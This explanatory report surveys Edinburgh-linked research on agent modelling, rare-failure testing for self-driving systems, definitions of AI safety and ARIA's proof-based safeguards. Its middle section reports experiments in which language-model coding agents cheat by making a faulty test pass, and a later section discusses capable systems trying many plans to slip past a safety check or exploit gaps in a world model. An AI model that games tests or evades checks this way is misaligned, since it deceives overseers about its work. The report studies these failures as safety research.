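A robot often can't see what its teammate sees or does. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey by Albrecht and Peter Stone, found relatively little work on learning models of other agents under these conditions. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht proposed LIAM, a method that uses the teammate's information only during training, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

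An encoder network turns the agent's own observations and actions up to time t into a short list of numbers, zₜ. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the other agent's current observation o′ₜ and action a′ₜ from that list. Training reduces the average over time of:

(decoded observation − o′ₜ)² − log p(a′ₜ | zₜ)

To do well, the encoder has to infer information about the other agent from the controlled agent's own experience. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, and the policy acts on the controlled agent's observation and zₜ.

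In one test, two agents each have to reach a landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, but at first neither knows what the other's messages mean. In one episode, LIAM's agent was red, but by step 7 its reconstruction wrongly indicated blue, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. After trying several messages and watching how the other agent reacted, it turned towards the red one. Across episodes, the reconstruction gave the right colour more than 90 per cent of the time after ten steps.

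The researchers compared LIAM with an agent that had no explicit model of others, and with one that could still see the other agent's observations and actions after training. In this test, in foraging, and in a game where the agent had to escape three predators, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of the better-informed agent. But as with GPL, the other agents used the same fixed policies in training and testing, ten in each game. The method also needs the other agent to affect what the learner sees, since otherwise the learner has no information about it. Papoudakis and colleagues left the problem of agents that try to deceive the model to future work.

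### From small games to teams of language models

These experiments used small networks trained from scratch, whereas many software agents in 2026 run on large language models. Albrecht's group used language models in its 2025 work on AXIS, but to explain agents' behaviour rather than test how they influence each other. In a Harvard Business School study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among language-model agents that write code.

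Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of code their teammates had submitted.

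The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4 |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34 |
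| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82 |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20 |

The label "accepted" clearly mattered, because identical code spread much less without it. The cheat also showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection. Even without an example, one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

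Models differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

An agent's behaviour in one team is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and this is the finding from small games that carries over best. This finding also weakens majority voting as a safeguard, since voting helps only when agents err independently. Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. But if three agents have all seen an accepted cheat and each cheats 94 per cent of the time, at least two of them will cheat in 99 per cent of cases.

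In shared experience actor-critic, however, the others' experience changes an agent's weights, whereas Vaid's agents had fixed weights and only the text they were given changed. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Removing the cheat from what agents can read may therefore work better than rejecting it, though Vaid did not test this.

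Foraging also lacks the main source of the problem, a faulty test that agents can exploit, because its rules determine exactly whether agents have collected an item. If the test were faulty, sharing experience would probably make the problem worse, because the loss reinforces any action that earns an unexpectedly high reward, whichever agent discovered it.

The type-based method can describe Vaid's agents, because a type may depend on everything that has happened so far. One type might be "always honest" and another "honest until it sees an accepted cheat". Both types predict the same behaviour from an agent working alone, so observing it alone would not change their relative probabilities. To tell them apart, someone has to think of the second type and then create a situation in which the agent sees an accepted cheat.

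The experiments were limited in that Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect was also weaker in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

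Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among a swarm of OpenAI agents through a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so its messages may have influenced them less than it appears. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

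Ad hoc teamwork suggests how to extend them. Researchers could place one language model in many teams, varying who joins and when. The other members would follow behaviours known to the researchers, including honest, careless and cheating ones. Some of these behaviours should be ones the model's developers had not seen in advance, to avoid the weakness in the tests of GPL and LIAM.

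## Searching for rare failures in robots and driving systems

Testing a system in many situations can still miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs. Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy have developed ways to find such failures in simulation and estimate how often they occur. Their methods need only observations of the system's behaviour, so they also work on neural networks far too large for the kind of proofs that Z3 produced for GRIT's decision trees.

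### Turning a rule into a score

Innes and Ramamoorthy write each safety requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. In their main driving study, the rule for a car that follows another is:

□[0,T] (distance to the car ahead ≥ 2 metres)

The box means "always", so from the start of the run to time T, the distance must never fall below 2 metres. A diamond, ◇, means "eventually". For a robot arm, ◇[0,1] (distance from gripper to cube ≤ 0.05 metres) requires the gripper to come within 5 centimetres of the cube in the first second.

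A search for failures also needs to know how close each run came to breaking the rule. For the car, the score is the worst moment of the run:

score = minimum over time of (distance − 2)

If the smallest distance is 2.6 metres, the score is 0.6, which is a near miss. If it is 1.5 metres, the score is −0.5 and the car has broken the rule. An "eventually" rule uses the score at the best moment instead of the worst, and two rules joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores.

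*Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2021) uses such scores to find where a simulated robot arm fails, with only a few dozen tests. A statistical model predicts the score in every untested situation, and the method next tests a situation where that prediction is most uncertain or most likely to be wrong. In one task, an arm trained by reinforcement learning had to knock a puck to a target and make it stay there, on a table more slippery than the one used in training. As expected, the puck overshot distant targets. But the tests also revealed a cluster of failures among targets on the near side, where the arm hit the puck too hard and could not get behind it in time to correct the shot.

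When the arm had to carry cubes of different weights, choosing tests this way worked only about as well as spacing them evenly, because the score jumped abruptly at the weights where the cube began to slip.

### Why random testing fails

A map of failures doesn't show how often they will happen. The obvious way to find out is to run the simulator many times and count. If each run fails with probability p, then N runs produce Np failures on average, and the count typically varies by about √(Np). The relative error is therefore:

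relative error ≈ √(Np) / Np = 1 / √(Np)

To estimate a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10 per cent, a tester needs about 100 failures. If the system fails once in 100,000 runs, that takes about 10 million runs. At five seconds each, one computer running in real time would need about 19 months.

Perception failures can be much rarer. Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle in every image for a full second. If the detector checks 20 images a second and has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the obstacle in each, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

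### Drawing more of the dangerous errors

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) estimated the crash rate of a camera-based automatic braking system. They presented the study at the ICRA robotics conference in 2023.

Simulated images look so different from real ones that a detector may make different mistakes on them. The researchers therefore replaced the camera and detector with a *perception error model*, a small network that imitates only the detector's mistakes. They ran a widely used detector, YOLO-V3, on real traffic photographs and recorded which of 37,498 obstacles it found. The network learned to predict the chance of detection from an obstacle's type, position, angle and degree of concealment. At each step of a simulation, the simulator uses this probability to decide at random whether the car detects the obstacle.

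*Importance sampling* then makes dangerous errors more common and corrects for having done so. Let p be the error model's probability for each detection or miss, and q the probability that the sampler uses instead. The estimate is:

crash probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ (over runs that crash) Π (over time steps) p / q

Suppose a crash requires three misses in a row, each with a real chance of 1 per cent, so the true probability of a crash is one in a million. If the sampler raises the chance of a miss to 50 per cent, about 125 of 1,000 runs will crash. Each crash gets a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 0.000008, so the estimated probability is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, which is again one in a million.

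A good q is hard to find, so *adaptive* sampling learns it in stages. The sampler starts with q close to the error model and runs 100 simulations. It ranks them by their rule scores, takes the few most dangerous, and adjusts q to make similar runs more likely, giving more weight to runs that the real detector could plausibly produce. None of the early runs has to crash, because near misses are enough to guide the changes to q.

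The weights can differ so much that one run dominates the learning. The researchers therefore raised them to the power of 0.1 during this phase, which turns a ratio of 10 billion into a ratio of 10. The final estimate uses the full weights.

### The braking test

In the CARLA driving simulator, the test car drove 15 metres behind another car at 70 kilometres an hour. The front car braked abruptly, and the test car applied its emergency brakes if it detected an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres between the cars counted as a crash.

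The researchers compared adaptive sampling with ordinary random runs and with a simple sampler that detected the front car half the time, whatever the distance. They trained the adaptive sampler in ten stages of 100 runs before doing the 100 runs reported in the table.

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed 50 per cent detection | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
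| Fixed 50 per cent detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed sampler caused more crashes, but they were very improbable because it also missed the front car when that made no difference. The adaptive sampler left the chance of detection at 98 to 99.9 per cent while the cars were far apart and lowered it only as they came close. Under the error model, its crashes were typically about 10⁶⁹ times as likely as the fixed sampler's.

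An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ means one crash in 200 trillion such stops, which nobody could check with random runs. The researchers relied instead on two indirect signs of success: about half the final runs crashed, and those crashes were relatively probable. The standard error was about three-quarters of the estimate. Two other ways of scoring the rule, which also measure how long the cars stay close together, gave estimates of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of score, but all three estimates used the same sampling method.

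### Checking the estimates against a known rate

Two years later the researchers tested that method on a problem where they could measure the right answer, and it failed badly. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) simulated a four-second lane change around a stationary obstacle, with two other vehicles merging nearby. They used 100,000 random runs to measure how often the car broke each of four rules that other researchers had translated from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic.

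| Rule | 100,000 random runs | 250 random runs | Adaptive sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't go faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

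Adaptive sampling underestimated every rate by a factor of more than 1,000. For the rule about holding up traffic, it produced more and more violations as it learned, while its estimate of their probability fell. It had apparently learned to cause a few unlikely kinds of failure while rarely sampling the common ones. A high share of crashes is therefore poor evidence that the sampler works. The braking estimate may also be far too low, although the lane change was a harder problem, with more vehicles and more features for the sampler to learn from.

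The new method, *splitting*, does not change the error probabilities, so it needs no correction. It starts with 250 runs and discards the 25 safest. It replaces each with a copy of a more dangerous run up to the moment that run's score first fell below the current threshold, then simulates the rest anew. It repeats the process with a stricter threshold each time. If each of 50 stages keeps 90 per cent of the runs and all the final runs break the rule, the estimated probability of breaking the rule is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

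Splitting came close to the measured rates for the first three rules, although its margins of error were at least 70 per cent of the estimates. Its estimate for the rarest violation was seven times the measured rate, but that rate is also uncertain because the 100,000 random runs produced only about five such violations. The results also depended on how many runs the method discarded at each stage. A poor choice could leave all the remaining runs with the same score, and the method could not then continue.

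### Describing a scenario in conversation

These methods search for failures within a scenario that someone has already written as a program. Engineers can write one in Scenic, a language in which a short program can describe many possible scenes because the computer fills in the unstated details at random. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes, 2023) used GPT-4 to write Scenic programs from English descriptions.

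People leave a lot out of such descriptions. "The car overtakes the one in front" usually implies that the cars are not at a crossroads, but the simulator may put them at one. In the Edinburgh system, the user watches the simulation and replies with a correction, such as asking for only one other vehicle. If a program does not run, the system automatically sends the error message back to GPT-4.

The system produced the intended scenario in 6 of 16 tests after one turn of conversation and in 8 after two. Further turns did not help, and GPT-4 often had trouble with details such as which way a pedestrian was walking relative to a car. One researcher acted as the user and could read the code, so the results don't show how well the system would work for someone who doesn't know Scenic.

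In a follow-up study, *Conversational Code Generation*, Rubavicius, Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 licensed drivers, who each described five diagrams of traffic situations. The researchers used CodeLlama, a small open model, and gave it the three most similar examples from a set of 105. Only 6 per cent of the 100 conversations succeeded at the first attempt, but 28 per cent succeeded within four turns. The team presented the work at a workshop in October 2025.

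Rubavicius and colleagues conclude that conversation is critical. However, each turn also gave the model another chance to write a correct program, and they did not test how often it would have succeeded by retrying with the original description. In 62.5 per cent of the failed conversations, at least one program did not run, for example because it contained the word "junction" where Scenic requires "intersection". In 82 per cent, at least one program ran but showed the wrong scene. The drivers' descriptions were often much longer than the examples, and some were not from the test car's point of view.

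### The governance and regulation node

The three studies by Innes and Ramamoorthy and the GPT-4 study were part of a £3.2 million project, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation. Ramamoorthy led it from November 2020 to October 2024, working with lawyers, ethicists, social scientists and computer scientists from Edinburgh and five other British universities. It studied how to certify machines that make their own decisions when existing rules assume that a person can step in, as a pilot can with an autopilot, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020). Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* also lists a legal support system for designers of AI vehicles and a study of trust in medical AI among the project's outputs. In *A response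 to the call for evidence*, Onitiu, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) advised the British government on its plans for regulating AI. These are research papers and advice, so they don't show whether any regulator has changed how it approves autonomous systems. The testing research has continued since the project ended, and Innes gave a talk on it at Edinburgh in February 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *IPAB Workshop* (2026).

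### What the simulator and the rule leave out

Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that an estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the simulator used to produce it. Their error model for the braking test was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.78 at telling detected obstacles from missed ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Small errors in such a model multiply over a series of misses. If a crash takes 20 misses in a row and each is twice as likely as the model predicts, the true crash rate is about a million times the estimate.

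The model also draws each detection independently, although real misses tend to cluster. A detector that misses images at random 1 per cent of the time has the same overall miss rate as one that works perfectly on 99 drives but detects nothing on the hundredth because of glare. But the probability of missing a car throughout a given second is 10⁻⁴⁰ for the first detector and 1 in 100 for the second. The braking study's model had no information about glare, weather or time of day, so it could not represent the second kind of detector. This is probably a bigger problem than any flaw in the sampling.

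The simulated crashes are more useful than their estimated probability. Engineers can replay a crash on a test track or in a more detailed simulator and fix its cause, even if they don't know how often it would happen. To estimate the crash rate on the road from the rate in one scenario, they would also need to know how often cars encounter that scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) adds that common statistical models of vehicle safety assume a constant failure rate, even though each software update may change it.

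A better simulator would not correct a badly chosen rule. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can satisfy a rule about keeping its distance from the car ahead, but the car behind may hit it. The braking study could not have revealed this, because its error model never produced false detections. The lane-change study included a rule against unnecessary braking, but some rules are much harder to formalise. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers not to "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". Whether a car obeys this depends on what the other driver would otherwise have done. The University of Edinburgh's *Ram Ramamoorthy and colleagues explore specifying for trustworthiness* (2024) warns that wrong assumptions about other drivers can undermine the safety of the whole system.

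Tests of this kind also can't find violations of a rule that nobody has written. For example, none of the four lane-change rules forbids overtaking a patrol car on its left while it is holding back traffic, so a car that did this at a safe distance would satisfy all four.

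## How Edinburgh researchers define AI safety and where they work on alignment

Innes and Ramamoorthy's search for rare crashes is safety research in the ordinary engineering sense. But many people use "AI safety" more narrowly, for research on whether advanced AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Most of the Edinburgh work on reliability and explanation counts as AI safety only if the term is used broadly, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue it should be in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Balint Gyevnar, who also developed CEMA, was then at Edinburgh and has since moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher.

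### The argument for a broad definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that equating AI safety with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, drives away researchers who want to make AI safe for other reasons. They also think it could mislead the public into believing that safety research deals only with extreme scenarios, and that people who reject predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general.

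They would instead treat AI safety as the latest branch of technological safety, after fields such as aviation and medicine. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) explains what this would mean for policy. Lawmakers could require tests and disclosures for AI systems in safety-critical settings, and set up a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. Lawmakers would not first have to agree on how likely extinction is. Neither author dismisses existential risk, and Kasirzadeh has also researched it.

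The claims about researchers, the public and resistance to safety measures are plausible, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not test them. Testing them would require asking people, and they reviewed published papers, which can show only what safety researchers have worked on.

### How the review chose its papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers with a term such as "machine learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The papers also had to mention a stage of a system's life, from design to removal, but common words such as "model" and "data" counted. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers on AI safety.

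They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not cite the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, or about 14 per cent. They read these and sorted the risks into eight types. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Type of risk | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Some of the training data has the wrong labels | 110 |
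| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a network reached its decision | 72 |
| System misspecification | Developers misjudge what the system has to do | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning | 54 |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters an input to fool the system | 49 |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 |
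| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or tampers with its reward | 20 |

The numbers add up to 475 because some papers address more than one type. Of the papers, 29 per cent address noise and outliers, and 5 per cent address undesirable behaviour.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put agents whose goals conflict with human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", and much of the work on understanding what a network is doing under "lack of monitoring", so the 5 per cent is not the share of research on misalignment. The papers that discuss extinction directly are rare in this collection, since they are among the 20 on undesirable behaviour.

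Most of the papers are practical. The two largest categories are papers that develop and test algorithms (115) and papers that train safer agents in simulation (86). Only seven papers test AI systems in the real world. The Edinburgh studies of driving also include little real-world testing.

### How much the search terms decided

In statistics and machine learning, a "robust" method is often one that tolerates noisy data and outliers, so a search for words beginning with "robust" will find many papers about handling such data.

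The screening should have removed papers unrelated to safety, but it may have missed some. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh plotted the terms that recur in the selected papers, including "robust extreme learning machine" (a type of neural network), "food safety" and "bus system". The last two are odd in a collection that is supposed to exclude narrow applications. Either the screening was loose or the plot included papers that later failed it.

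The search also missed relevant work. A paper about how a superintelligent system might seize power would not appear if its title, abstract and keywords contained none of the three safety words. More importantly, alignment researchers often publish on preprint sites or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the forums and most preprints. They traced citations to compensate, but this supplied only 4 per cent of the papers they screened. The search also closed less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, before much of the research on misalignment in language models appeared.

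The ranking of the eight risks is therefore weak evidence about what safety researchers care about most. The more modest conclusion, that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, doesn't depend on the ranking. Even without the 110 papers on noise and outliers, 273 would remain, and few of those discuss extinction. But sharing a few keywords with alignment research doesn't show that these papers address the same problem.

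### Adding papers from AI laboratories

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) enlarged the collection, which provides a partial test of the first result. They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bringing the number of safety papers to 1,780. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics.

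In the enlarged collection, system misspecification replaced noise and outliers in first place, which supports the suspicion that the original search favoured noise. Misalignment still did not rank first. The most common problems under system misspecification were poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and flawed benchmarks. Ordinary engineering problems remained prominent even after the researchers added work from the laboratories where much alignment research takes place.

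The two rankings are not strictly comparable because the second collection runs to July 2025 and its list of risks no longer has a separate category for undesirable behaviour. One author labelled all 3,550 papers using only their titles and abstracts. The choice of organisations, like the search terms, also affects the result. The authors' list includes the Autonomous Agents Research Group, the name of Stefano Albrecht's group, so they count research on agents that learn together as AI safety.

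Ethics and safety researchers both study explanations of AI decisions. Ethics researchers mostly want them so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. For example, someone refused a loan needs an explanation they can use to challenge the decision, but an engineer monitoring a model needs to know what is happening inside it, even if nobody else could follow the explanation. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

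Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of safety papers have become more like those of ethics papers. The fields may be converging, though they note that AI writing tools could also be making all papers sound alike. They recommend that the two fields work together on shared problems while being open about their disagreements. They set aside cases where the two fields' aims might be incompatible.

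### What safety engineers mean by safety

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025), both at the University of York, trace how the meaning of "safety" has changed rather than propose a definition of AI safety. They start from a common definition in safety engineering, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and what counts as acceptable differs between industries.

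Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of safety has since expanded to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing. The psychologist Nick Haslam described the same pattern in the word "bullying", which once referred to repeated, intentional aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague at work. Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether the change in "safety" is good overall. A broader concept can draw attention to overlooked harms, but it can also make serious ones seem trivial.

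This history supports Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's claim that existential risk is a recent addition to the idea of safety and not its core. But the engineering definition excludes some of the research they count as safety work. A method that helps a network sort blurred holiday photographs makes the network more reliable, but it is relevant to safety only if a mistake could hurt someone.

Human extinction, on the other hand, would plainly be a harm to human health, but it is hard to fit into safety engineering because risk also depends on likelihood. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of past failures. No such records exist for systems more capable than people, so the usual methods can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

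### Systems that work against their safeguards

Alignment researchers object to a single broad category for a more basic reason: making systems reliable doesn't stop them from pursuing the wrong aim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked in its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions "even when they are attempting to", and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Neither question is about accidents. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, warned that misaligned and highly capable systems might act in ways people could not control, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

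Engineers can usually assume that a fault doesn't respond to the safeguards against it. A brake, for example, doesn't wear differently because an inspector is coming. But a capable system with the wrong aim might look for whatever the inspection misses. If a safety check misses one harmful plan in 1,000, a single harmful plan produced by accident has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. If the system can try 1,000 different plans against a copy of the check, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 10,000 plans, it is more than 99.99 per cent. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, therefore argues that solutions must be "robust to optimization pressure", according to the UK AI Security Institute.

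Making a system tolerate noise doesn't ensure that it pursues the right goal. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin was robust, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that fixes for today's systems will not work on superintelligent ones. She points out that safety engineering has always developed gradually. Early aircraft inspections grew into strict rules over decades as people learned from failures, and she thinks AI standards could too. This is a good reason to start now with the failures people can already observe. But aviation could learn from crashes because investigators knew when one had happened and no single crash threatened everyone. Alignment researchers worry about failures that a system conceals or that are too large to recover from.

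The engineering tradition already includes computer security, where attackers look for gaps in the defences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count attacks on AI systems among their eight risks. AISI's question of how to stop a system that attempts something dangerous resembles a bank's problem of guarding against its own staff, and security engineers have relevant experience. The question of how to build a system that makes no such attempt has no close equivalent in aviation or security, because engineers in those fields do not design attackers' motives.

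A broad definition therefore reasonably describes who works on AI safety, but it does not identify which research would help against misalignment. Someone choosing one project to fund would still need to ask whether the project's method works on a system that adapts to that method.

There is also little sign that alignment has taken funding away from other research. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project later awarded £27 million to its first 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *The Alignment Project*, a later AISI notice on the fund, describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are more concerned with public attention than with money,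 and these sums don't measure attention.

### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Edinburgh's most direct link to research on controlling advanced AI is in theoretical computer science. Ohad Kammar, of the School's Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science, led a project in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, his team included Justus Matthiesen and Jesse Sigal.

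The programme relies on a *world model*, a *specification* and a *proof certificate*. The world model describes mathematically how a system's surroundings behave, including what is uncertain about them. The specification defines acceptable behaviour, for example by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome. The proof certificate is evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model, and a computer can check it quickly.

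As a simplified example, suppose a robot has to move away from a ledge on slippery ground. In the world model, it slips one metre towards the ledge with probability 0.2 in each second and otherwise moves one metre away. The robot starts five metres from the ledge, and the specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that it ever reaches it. The certificate can be a single function of the distance x:

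V(x) = (1/4)ˣ

0.2 × V(x − 1) + 0.8 × V(x + 1) = V(x)

The function equals 1 at the ledge, and the second line shows that its expected value stays the same from one second to the next. A standard theorem about such functions then implies that the chance of ever reaching the ledge is at most the function's starting value. That value is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so the robot meets the specification.

A suitable function can be very hard to find for a realistic system, but it is much easier to check. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for one, as long as a small, trusted program checks the result. Milner's group at Edinburgh used this principle for theorems in LCF in the 1970s, and researchers now apply it to the behaviour of machines.

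A certificate also holds whatever the reason for the system's behaviour, so it covers misaligned systems as well as unreliable ones. A system can't get around a valid proof by trying many plans, because the proof covers all of them. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, made a similar point about training in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but cheating is much harder when the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case.

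The weak points are the world model and the specification. If the robot really slips 30 per cent of the time, its chance of reaching the ledge is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4 per cent, nearly 15 times the limit in the proof. A capable system with the wrong aim might find and exploit such differences between the model and the world. It could also cause a harm that the specification doesn't mention, the same problem that Innes and Ramamoorthy face with unwritten traffic rules.

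### Kammar's part in the programme

Proving things about world models requires a precise language for writing them. Kammar's team set out to base one on *quasi-Borel spaces*, a mathematical framework for probability. Standard probability theory works well for random numbers but has no general way to handle random functions, which world models need. For example, an engineer may be unsure how a car's braking distance depends on the wetness of the road, and that relationship is a function. The standard theory starts from the sets of outcomes that have a probability. A quasi-Borel space instead specifies the permitted ways of generating a random outcome, which works for functions as well as numbers.

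The team planned to make its language a common basis into which other groups in the programme could translate their own. It also wanted computers to check that statements in the language were consistent and to track changes between versions.

ARIA now lists Kammar's project as closed, along with six of the other 21 projects on mathematical theory. The programme has also changed direction. Nora Ammann, now its director, explains in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally sought agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeeper" systems that verify its actions. She considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before. AI had also improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to the mathematical tools. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity,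 and is due to end in late 2027.

The new aim is further from alignment. Proving that a firewall has no flaws protects it against attack by people or AI systems, but doesn't make the AI systems any less likely to attack. The mathematics is useful for either purpose.

Some of it is also useful well beyond AI. Kammar and Pretnar (2026), in *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning*, a paper that acknowledges Safeguarded AI funding, study how to avoid repeating the same work for symmetrical cases. In the puzzle game 2048, for example, a player can slide numbered tiles in four directions. A programmer could write the rule for sliding left and get the other three by rotating the board, sliding left and rotating it back:

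result(a) = c(a)⁻¹ · f(c(a) · a)

Here a is the board and the chosen direction, c(a) is the rotation that turns that direction to the left, f is the rule for sliding left, and c(a)⁻¹ is the reverse rotation. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove one case and write that the others follow "without loss of generality". A person can usually fill in the missing steps, but a proof-checking program needs them spelled out. Kammar and Pretnar worked out when the construction gives the only answer that respects the symmetry. They left implementing it in software for later.

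### Other grants, training and students

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also funded Edinburgh researchers through a separate programme on making society more resilient to AI, with grants of up to £200,000. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists two projects led from the University, one of which is a guide for investment strategies, and a third, shared with Glasgow, on AI in wearable devices.

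The third is the closest to alignment. Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen received a grant to study how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. AISI wants such research to show how agents might come to compete or collude when their designers didn't intend it. The project could connect the School's work on language models with its older work on agents that learn together.

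Elsewhere in the School, research that mentions alignment, such as spectral editing and the reasoning-length study with Anthropic, is mostly about narrower questions.

Gyevnar's work on *AI Safety for Everyone* received funding from a centre for doctoral training in natural language processing. The national funding body UK Research and Innovation jointly funds the centre with Edinburgh's School of Informatics and its School of Philosophy, Psychology and Language Sciences. Students interested in AI safety also have their own group, AI Safety Hub Edinburgh.
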